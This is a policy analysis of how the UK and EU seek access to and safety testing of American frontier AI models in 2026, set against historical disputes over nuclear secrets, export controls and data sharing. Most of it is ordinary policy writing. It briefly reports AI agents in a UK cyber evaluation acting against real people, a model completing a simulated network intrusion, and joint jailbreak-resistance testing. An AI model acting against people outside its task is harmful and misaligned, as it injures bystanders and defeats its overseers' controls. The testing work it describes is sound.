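He was more hopeful about the coercion shield because it would only require Washington to keep allowing chip sales. Nvidia would lobby for the allies because it wants their business. It would not support a demand for slower or more cautious development, since it would sell fewer chips if labs slowed down.

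Allies can use energy and building sites more effectively to demand safety measures. A government can refuse a building permit without breaking an existing contract, or grant one on conditions, such as requiring the company to tell inspectors about very large training runs. Its position is strongest before construction starts. Even then, a company that dislikes the conditions can look for a host that imposes fewer, and the Gulf states have plenty of money and energy. Industrial data loses its bargaining value even faster, because a firm can't take back what a lab has already learned from the data. Manufacturers could demand models that work reliably in their own plants, but that would do little to limit a model's ability to help with a cyberattack elsewhere.

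Market access is an unusual form of leverage because it is more useful for securing safety rules than for securing access to American models. Threatening to keep those models out of Europe makes little sense as a way to obtain them, but it gives labs a reason to accept safety rules, as the optimists argue. How well the threat works depends on the size of the demand. A lab would probably accept testing or disclosure that cost it a few million euros to keep its European customers. It would fight a rule that held back its best model for six months, and it could expect help from Washington. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has already linked access to American AI to unrelated trade demands. Leicht also worries that the administration could retaliate on tariffs, intelligence sharing or Ukraine.

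An ally with expertise can gain influence by offering help. Leicht's claim that allies had no technical edge was never quite true of Britain, which he described a few months later as "uniquely aware" of what AI would mean. UK AISI got to test Anthropic's models before release without threatening anyone, and labs benefit when skilled outsiders find flaws before criminals do. This is the best evidence that an ally without a frontier lab can have some influence on safety. But the June order applied to British evaluators too, so being useful to a lab did not protect them from the US government.

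Most of these assets would be worth more if allies combined them, but each ally would have to trust the others to hold firm while Washington offered them separate deals. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. In *Europe 2031*, the EU can't find enough votes to use its own trade weapon when Washington rations AI. American officials would have noticed such divisions and would put a low value on k. So allies face an assurance game of their own, in which they have to trust one another before any of them can put much pressure on Washington.

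## What earlier disputes over technology between allies show

Allies doubted American promises about technology long before AI, and some of those disputes are old enough that their outcomes are known. Useful comparisons include the disputes over atomic secrets after 1945, over who should inspect Europe's nuclear plants, over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and over American surveillance from 2013. In the inspection dispute, allies objected to rules that bound them but not the countries that already had the bomb. In the other three, they thought the United States had broken its word or overridden their interests.

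### Atomic secrets, 1946–1958

Britain joined its wartime atomic project to the American one under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. A year later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in another secret paper to keep working together after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the paper did not bind his successor. When a British officer raised it that June, the Americans could not find their copy. President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective co-operation" in November 1945, but his officials took it to cover only basic research.

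Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. It barred exchanges with other countries even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on weapons data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements, but while debating the bill they learned that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had been caught spying for the Soviet Union. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, had protested to Truman that the November promise had to mean at least a full exchange of information, according to Truman's account in *Control of Atomic Weapons* (Papers Past).

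The British resented this for years. In June 1947 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador, Douglas, that people in London felt Washington had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947), Douglas reported replying that the law left his government no choice. Although Bevin thought the Americans had broken their word, he agreed in the same conversation that Britain would approve nothing in the United Nations arms-control talks on atomic energy until it had consulted them again.

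Britain also began building its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. In the meantime it had some bargaining power, because Lancashire held large stocks of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo that the Americans wanted. In January 1948 Britain gave the United States access to the ore and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used an atomic bomb, and it received limited technical information in return. In 1949 it turned down an American offer of bombs in exchange for a smaller British programme, because it did not want to depend on another country for such a weapon.

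The United States and Britain stopped exchanging weapon designs for 12 years, and two events in late 1957 helped to restart the exchange. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb on 8 November. Between those dates, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, declared that national self-sufficiency was out of date, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Only a year earlier, the Suez crisis had brought relations between the two countries to a low point.

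The new law allowed exchanges of weapons data only with a country that had made "substantial progress" on its own atomic weapons and was contributing materially to the common defence (U.S. Congress, 1958). Only Britain qualified. It signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the law. At their first technical meeting, the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British disclosed seven. One British scientist estimated that Britain had gained two years of knowledge, and the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that some British advances would help the United States.

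The agreement is still in force and covers safety as well as weapons. The exchanges help both countries understand how safe, secure and effective their stockpiles are, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. The agreement has no court or arbitrator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes 2024 changes that removed the last expiry date, made the submarine propulsion terms reciprocal, and confirmed that the two governments would settle disagreements by talking to each other.

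British officials have never taken nuclear cooperation with the United States for granted. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a 1987 memo to the defence secretary that described the exchange as "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". According to the memo, the United States had withdrawn support on everything except basic technology between 1963 and 1971, when Britain did little or no testing.

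An allied government could take this as a reason to build its own frontier model, as Leicht proposes for the worst case. Washington resumed sharing nuclear secrets after Britain had shown that it could manage without them. But Sputnik came only five weeks before the British test, so it is hard to know how much the test contributed. France tested a bomb in 1960 and never received an agreement of similar scope. Britain's route to cooperation also added another nuclear power, so it is a poor model for anyone who wants fewer dangerous systems.

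### Euratom's inspectors, 1957–1977

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. It had its own inspectors to check that nobody diverted nuclear material from its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded a few months later with a similar task worldwide. Kratzer notes in a chapter on the origins of IAEA safeguards that the United States and Euratom changed the wording of their cooperation agreement to reduce the conflict between the two systems.

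The conflict came back with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow had largely drafted. It required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but not countries that had them. West German and Italian plants would be open to the agency's inspectors, some perhaps from the Soviet bloc, while French and British plants could stay closed. Governments worried about commercial secrets and disliked the suggestion that Euratom's inspectors could not be trusted.

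Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but said they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Talks began in November 1971 and took seven rounds, according to the IAEA. The parties signed the agreement in April 1973, along with Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the European Community by then. It took effect in 1977, eight years after the five signed the treaty.

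The seven countries accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA 1973). Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA agreed to verify their findings. The agency could make its own measurements, but it had to take account of how well Euratom's system worked. Member states sent the European Commission monthly reports on the material they held, according to Reuters. The Commission could enforce this because the members had given Euratom powers that applied directly in their national law, according to the agreement's preamble, published by Likumi.lv.

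Britain and the United States offered to open some of their civil plants to inspectors as well, as a gesture towards equal treatment. Britain's agreement with the IAEA and Euratom took effect in August 1978 and was the first by a nuclear-weapon state, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). It was voluntary, and Britain decided which plants the inspectors could see.

Nuclear inspection in Europe is probably the closest precedent for allied AI testing, and it supports the optimists. European governments that disliked the terms on offer ended up with two sets of inspectors. The two bodies duplicated each other's inspections, so in 1992 they agreed to share more of the work. But they could compare results, which pessimists fear rival AI testers would stop doing. For AI, UK AISI or the AI Office might test a model and CAISI might repeat a sample of the tests, or the reverse. Measuring what a model can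 do is much harder than counting uranium, though, so two teams' results would be harder to compare.

### CoCom and the Siberian pipeline, 1981–1982

The United States, its main NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree which technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* dates CoCom to 1950. It had no founding treaty. Members decided unanimously which technology to restrict, and each government then issued or refused its own export licences.

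The dispute began with a plan to bring Siberian gas to western Europe through a pipeline that European companies would help to build. In April 1981 President Reagan pressed the West German chancellor to drop the plan, and that July he raised it again with the chancellor and the French president. His administration argued mainly that the gas would leave NATO allies open to Soviet threats to cut it off, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In this case the Americans were the ones warning Europe about dependence on a supplier.

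After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. European governments were furious because they had signed contracts, they thought American law should not govern companies on their territory, and Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before.

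Britain and France ordered companies on their soil to honour the contracts. When the French government requisitioned equipment from Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, Washington punished the subsidiary by cutting it off from American technology. American officials had reason to expect trouble. The CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* noted that allies had consistently resisted controls that went beyond strategic security. In 1980, when American sanctions over Afghanistan stopped sales of a steel mill and an aluminium smelter, French and German firms took over the business.

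Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, about five months after he had extended them. In an address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he admitted that the allies had disagreed with him but announced that they had now reached substantial agreement on a plan of action. Washington had wanted the plan to include a limit on new purchases of Soviet gas, additions to the CoCom list and common licensing procedures, according to a paper in the Reagan Library. The November agreement was mostly a programme of studies, along with a new push in negotiations already under way, according to the CIA's *SIG-IEP Review of Public Information Strategy for East-West Economic Work Program*. France would not accept even that in exchange for an end to the sanctions, and publicly dissociated itself from the deal, as The Press' *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982) reported.

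CoCom survived the pipeline dispute and lasted until 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A difference in trust can't explain why its export control list outlived the pipeline ban, because the same governments were dealing with the same American administration in the same year. The allies agreed with the list's purpose and could veto additions to it, but the United States imposed the ban without consulting them and for a purpose they rejected.

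CoCom's weakness was that each member policed its own companies. Although the members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm secretly sold it machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers in the 1980s, and the sales took years to come to light.

The June 2026 order and the 1982 pipeline ban both used American export law against people outside the United States without the allies' consent. In 1982, European governments could order a factory in France to ship its compressors, but in 2026 they could not order Anthropic to turn its models back on, and there was nothing on their territory to requisition. Belfield's idea of letting licensed bodies in each allied country hold a model's weights would give allied governments something to requisition.

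### Data sharing after Snowden, 2013–2025

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on the agency's mass surveillance. Press reports based on them later alleged that the NSA had also been reading SWIFT's payment messages directly. The leaks put two transatlantic arrangements in doubt, with very different outcomes.

From 2000, Safe Harbor let American companies bring Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that this gave his Facebook data no protection from American intelligence agencies. The EU's Court of Justice agreed and struck the arrangement down in October 2015. Its successor, Privacy Shield, added an American ombudsperson to handle complaints. The court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020 because American surveillance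 was still too broad and the ombudsperson was neither independent nor able to give intelligence agencies binding orders.

The data kept flowing throughout, mostly under standard contracts that the Commission had approved. A third arrangement in 2023 added a special American review body whose decisions bind the agencies, and a lower EU court upheld the arrangement in September 2025. Each of the higher court's earlier rulings thus got Europeans somewhat stronger protection without ending the exchange.

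The other arrangement lets the US Treasury search SWIFT data for terrorist funding. The Treasury had been obtaining the data by subpoena since shortly after the September 2001 attacks, but it needed the EU's consent once SWIFT began keeping European messages in Europe. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010. In response, SWIFT pointed out that the Treasury's searches were already targeted, audited and monitored. Parliament accepted a revised version that July. Under its terms, the EU's police agency checks each American request for data, a European official at the Treasury can block individual searches, and the two sides hold regular joint reviews.

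After the leaks, the European Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to ask the Commission to suspend the TFTP agreement, according to its *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013). The Commission declined. Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, had told members of Parliament a month before the vote that the agreement existed to stop Europeans' data from being exposed without legal safeguards (Malmström (2013), in *Intervention by Cecilia Malmström on the EU-US TFTP Agreement*). European governments also benefited from the agreement. Over three years they had made 158 requests and received 924 investigative leads, according to Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances*. The Commission had considered building a European system instead but found that it would be expensive, hard to run and also intrusive, as L24 reported.

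The benefits of the SWIFT agreement, and the harm of doing without them, probably mattered more to its survival than inspection did. The inspectors could see only what the Treasury did and could not check whether the NSA was reading the same messages by another route. On that question, the Commission accepted a written assurance from the US government, while many members of Parliament were still asking for proof. Much of the evidence of the agreement's value also came from the US government. The European Commission and U.S. Treasury Department state in their joint report that the Treasury provided the information for it.

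Different institutions also judged the two arrangements. Schrems could challenge Safe Harbor in court, while the Commission decided whether to keep the SWIFT agreement, which it had negotiated itself. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice, which had ruled on Safe Harbor, blocked a draft agreement on airline passenger data with Canada, a country that few Europeans distrusted. The SWIFT agreement might not have survived a similar review by the court.

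### Why some arrangements lasted

The table compares seven arrangements from these disputes. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Arrangement | Benefit to both sides | Outside checks | Shared threat | Allies' say over the terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic promises | Yes, but Congress saw little | None | Weak after 1945 | Some, in secret | Ended in 1946 |
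| Mutual Defence Agreement | Yes | Few | Soviet Union | Yes | In force |
| Euratom–IAEA agreement | Yes | Strong | Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | In force |
| CoCom list | Yes | Weak | Soviet military power | Yes, a veto | Lasted until 1994 |
| Pipeline sanctions | No | None | Disputed | None | Withdrawn in five months |
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | Yes, through trade | Weak | None | Yes | Struck down |
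| SWIFT agreement | Yes | Strong, but only for the Treasury | Terrorism | Yes | In force |

Every arrangement that lasted benefited both sides, although mutual benefit is easier to see once an arrangement has survived. Benefit alone wasn't enough, since Safe Harbor also benefited both sides and did not last. A common threat was even less reliable. Britain and the United States both feared the Soviet Union throughout the early 1950s but did not exchange weapon designs.

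Independent inspection mattered less than the optimists might expect. The Mutual Defence Agreement has hardly any, and CoCom worked badly without it but lasted more than forty years. Inspection seems to have been essential mainly where outsiders could end the arrangement. The European Parliament would not have accepted the SWIFT agreement without its European checks, and the EU Court of Justice rejected Privacy Shield largely because no independent body could overrule the American agencies.

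The cases differ more clearly in how much say allies had over the terms. The McMahon Act and the pipeline ban were both American decisions that allies first had to accept and then worked around. The arrangements that lasted came out of negotiations in which allies could refuse, and sometimes did. In 2010 the European Parliament withheld its consent until it got better terms. It had bargaining power because the data were on European soil and Washington could not easily get them any other way. In June 2026, by contrast, the EU joined Pax Silica without the guarantee of access it had asked for. This supports Leicht's emphasis on bargaining power, though in 2010 Europeans used theirs to get inspectors and legal safeguards as well as access.

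It also mattered who made the promise. The wartime atomic agreements were secret understandings between leaders, and they fell apart after Roosevelt died and Congress, unaware of them, passed a conflicting law. The 1958 agreement had an act of Congress behind it. Allies who want guaranteed access to frontier models would probably do better with a public commitment in American law, even though a later Congress could repeal it, than with an official's private assurances.

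Allies distrusted the United States in nearly all of these cases, but distrust did not determine which arrangements survived. It did change what allies asked for. The British wanted their own bomb, Euratom's members wanted to keep their inspectors, and the European Parliament wanted an official in the US Treasury.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Four well-known disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample. People remember disputes that ended in a treaty or a court ruling, and tend to forget cooperation that never started because allies didn't trust each other enough to propose it. All four cases centre on western Europe, so they are a weak guide to how Japan or South Korea would behave. None of them involved an American threat to take an ally's territory, as the Greenland dispute did.

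Another difference is that governments owned the bombs and the designs, so two governments could agree to share them. Private companies make frontier models, and they have their own customers, competitors and lawyers. The June order reached allies through a letter to one company. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) called the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An agreement between governments would also have to bind the labs, as the SWIFT agreement binds a private cooperative. CoCom and the pipeline dispute are better comparisons in this respect, since they too concerned what companies could sell.

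Most of the arrangements that lasted were also not the kind of safety agreement that matters for AI. The Mutual Defence Agreement helped two countries improve their weapons. CoCom kept technology from an enemy but did nothing to make its members' own use of that technology safer. Only Euratom's agreement with the IAEA required allies to accept limits on themselves and let outsiders check compliance, and it took the longest to negotiate of the three European settlements. Washington may now expect the kind of contribution that Congress demanded in 1958. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes an administration that judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. An ally could meet that test and still have no influence over how carefully American labs develop AI.

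AI and the disputes over it also move much faster. The McMahon Act kept Britain out of US nuclear cooperation for 12 years, Reagan's extended pipeline sanctions lasted five months, and the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. A quick reversal limits the damage of any one dispute but leaves little time to negotiate safeguards while there is still pressure to agree. The Euratom countries could wait eight years because a reactor built in 1969 was much the same in 1977. If talks on an AI testing agreement took eight years, the agreement would have to cover many generations of models that nobody had seen when the talks began.

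## Has distrust kept allies out of shared model evaluation?

None of the ten founding members of the International Network has left since it began in November 2024, despite a change of American president, the Greenland dispute and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. Members still meet and publish advice on how to test AI. They have had more trouble getting access to the newest American models for testing, though Britain has had more success than the EU.

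### How the network tests models together

The United States chaired the network at first. In a pilot exercise before the founding meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general knowledge, its command of several languages, and its tendency to invent things when answering questions about a supplied text. Small differences in method and settings affected the results, so the teams had to agree on these details before they could compare findings.

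In 2025 Singapore's institute led a larger exercise to test whether models' safeguards also work outside English. The participants chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested the models on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Another language model and human reviewers both graded the answers, which let the teams check the automated grader.

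The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions. An evaluator in London would struggle to do this work alone, because it requires people who can judge whether an answer in Telugu or Kiswahili is harmful.

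Like the British and American test of Kimi K3, the exercise required little trust because it used open-weight models and exposed no lab's secrets. Yet the joint report names participants from all of the ten members except the United States, which had helped lead the pilot.

### What the 2026 guidance settles

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, renamed the network and made Britain its coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute had dropped the word "safety" from its name a few months earlier, and the network's decision to do the same probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

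The members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open what evaluators should keep secret, what they should test first when money is short, and how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and data around the model.

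They completed their first best-practice guide around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide, written for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build, explains how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and find errors. It also covers the settings and scoring rules that make two teams' results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

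Scoring rules can change a test result a great deal. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which counts it as a success when its model GPT-6 Astra refuses a dangerous task in a capability test, because it assumes the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 30% if refusals count as failures. Two governments using different rules could each suspect the other of distorting the danger, even though both had seen the same behaviour.

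Three members also published papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as test questions about biological weapons or instructions for a successful jailbreak. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, and the Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole systems. None of this requires a government to share sensitive results with other members or gives any government access to a model. The network has therefore made progress mainly on the parts of shared evaluation that distrust affects least.

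The United States is still one of the network's ten members. The Seoul guide is meant to complement guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, so the members continue to build on American methods. But the US government no longer chairs the network, and the AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no American paper. No member appears to have announced that it is reducing its role.

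### British testing before release

UK AISI and CAISI at first worked on American models side by side. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers in both countries access to their models, and the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models, according to CyberScoop. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the collaboration as voluntary and says the labs provided deep access to their systems. In April 2026 UK AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

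The US government later abandoned its hands-off policy and announced that a task force from several agencies would evaluate new models before release (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*). When the June order cut off foreigners, the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organizations could use the latest frontier models, a choice the labs had previously made. A White House official replied that the government did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

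Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time the institute had not had access to a major model before launch, and that comparable American organizations had received the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist in line with the administration. The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic in public and pointed out that its institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

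Anthropic has not explained its decision. It might have been worried about security at UK AISI, which had reported in August that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). However, nobody involved has publicly linked the pause to Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Similar accidents had also happened in Anthropic's own tests.

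American policy is another possible explanation. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quoted a senior official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that is true, the policy may also have covered Mythos 5.1. The policy doesn't easily explain the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first.

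The White House wanted to secure American systems before the labs shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This has some logic, since a model that finds software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks. But it treats British government testers as a security risk and delays the help they could give in finding the model's own flaws. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

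On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, less than three weeks after it became public. Labs could again give Britain models before release without angering Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the labs still decide whether to offer a model, and the White House can ask them to hold one back again.

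Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, expects more such refusals because Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concludes instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory, though a British law would not help when Washington refuses.

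The table sets British access beside that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Published test results in April | No access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release | Began testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected partners | No access before release | No access by 10 September |
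| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | Had access within about a week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | White House asked the labs to wait | Nothing reported |

### Why ENISA waited for Mythos 5

ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Anthropic, Washington and Brussels each seem to have caused part of the delay.

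Anthropic was probably responsible for much of the EU's first two months without access. It initially gave Mythos to about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and later to British financial institutions. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the company held four or five meetings with the European Commission, but that the talks stalled. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

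Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, and Anthropic offered ENISA access that weekend. Anthropic may not have been able to decide alone, since Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported that a final decision would probably need further approval.

The EU was partly responsible for the next delay. It had to set up a secure way to use the model before it could accept the offer, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source close to the talks said that agreeing on secure terms was now the priority. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial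 Times.

This last point is the best evidence that European distrust slowed the process. A model that searches EU networks for weaknesses produces a list of them, and the EU had good reason to worry about an American company holding that list, because the CLOUD Act could let American authorities demand it. But the EU continued to seek access while negotiating the terms on which it would use the model.

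The suspension on 12 June interrupted these talks. The Next Web listed ENISA among the organizations that lost access that day, but the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). The Commission's statement is more reliable and matches what ENISA had said in early June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that the Commission confirmed ENISA's meeting with Anthropic, arranged for 18 June, although the order was still in force.

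ENISA got access about 100 days after the offer, and the American order was in force for only 18 of those days. Most of the wait, ten weeks, came after Washington lifted the order. American restrictions may still have caused part of that delay, because Mythos 5 was at first available again only to approved American organizations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) instead emphasizes months of hard negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model. None of the participants has published enough to show how much of the ten-week delay each side caused.

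ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This much faster access suggests that European procedures can't explain the whole delay in getting Mythos. But the comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI released Astra to the public, while Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. ENISA had also already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), so some of the arrangements were probably in place.

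ENISA's access is narrower than the best access UK AISI has had. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, such as finding flaws in European software before attackers do, and it received the model three months after release. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, although a version with fewer safeguards could give very different results.

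The Commission and ENISA are working on a standard procedure for access to advanced models. They also plan to build a secure testing platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre by the end of 2026. This should shorten the part of the delay that Brussels can control.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to evaluate general-purpose models without relying entirely on a lab's goodwill. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office do this when the information a lab has supplied is not enough to judge compliance with the act, or when a model may pose a risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its purpose and a deadline.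 A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In May, the Commission said it would use the AI Office's powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. ENISA obtained the model less than six weeks after those powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether the powers made a difference. The published evidence suggests that Anthropic agreed voluntarily. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how well the power works.

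Article 92 is a weaker tool for testing models before release. The act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so the AI Office may have no right to a model that a lab has shown only to American partners. An American export order could also forbid what the AI Office demands. The lab would then have to break one of the two laws, and it would probably obey the American government, which can prosecute its executives.

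Staffing is also a problem. Stan reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people to cover every lab with a powerful general-purpose model on the EU market. New versions appear every few weeks, and in September alone, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six. Unless the office accepts some of UK AISI's or CAISI's results, it will have to test only a few models, after customers have started using them. The network's guide could help by making those results easier to compare with the office's own.

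Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. These teams could examine a model while the lab was still training it, which would fix the main weakness of Article 92. The idea became more plausible in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. But American law would apply to a European team in San Francisco. The June order, for example, would have excluded it. Hungary's plan would therefore need the US government's consent, preferably on terms that would hold during another security scare.

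Martino Lena adds that access alone would leave many safety decisions to the labs, such as when to stop testing or what counts as an adequate result. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of these decisions and make each lab explain how it made them. How labs treat refusals would be a good entry, because a difference of 40 percentage points can depend on it.

### Refusing to join or being refused

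Almost every public dispute over model testing in 2026 began with an ally asking for access. Britain asked for an exemption in June, the Commission sent officials to San Francisco, and Hungary wants European inspectors inside the labs. The refusals and delays came mainly from Anthropic and the White House. So far, these disputes do little to support the claim that distrust makes allies unwilling to test models with Americans. If anything, doubt about American supply seems to have made the EU more eager to examine the models itself.

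The evidence is biased, though, because requests for access often reach the newspapers, while decisions not to share a finding usually stay secret. The negotiations over Mythos also show that a government can want access and still distrust its supplier enough to slow the talks.

Many governments also take little part in testing because they lack the skills. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based body, and relies on public information, so it may miss work that governments keep secret. Still, a country without a testing team has nothing to contribute to a joint test, whether or not it trusts Washington.

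Britain's close security ties with the United States may explain why UK AISI got Mythos in April and ENISA did not. The two countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and a lab might more readily trust British officials with a model that can break into computers. But these ties have given Britain little protection when Washington is worried about security. Britain got no exemption in June, and in September the White House singled out British testers.

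UK AISI's expertise explains its early access at least as well. The institute also can't fine labs, whereas a bad evaluation result in the EU could lead to penalties. That might make a lab more cautious about giving the EU access, although OpenAI quickly gave ENISA its models despite the AI Office's new powers.

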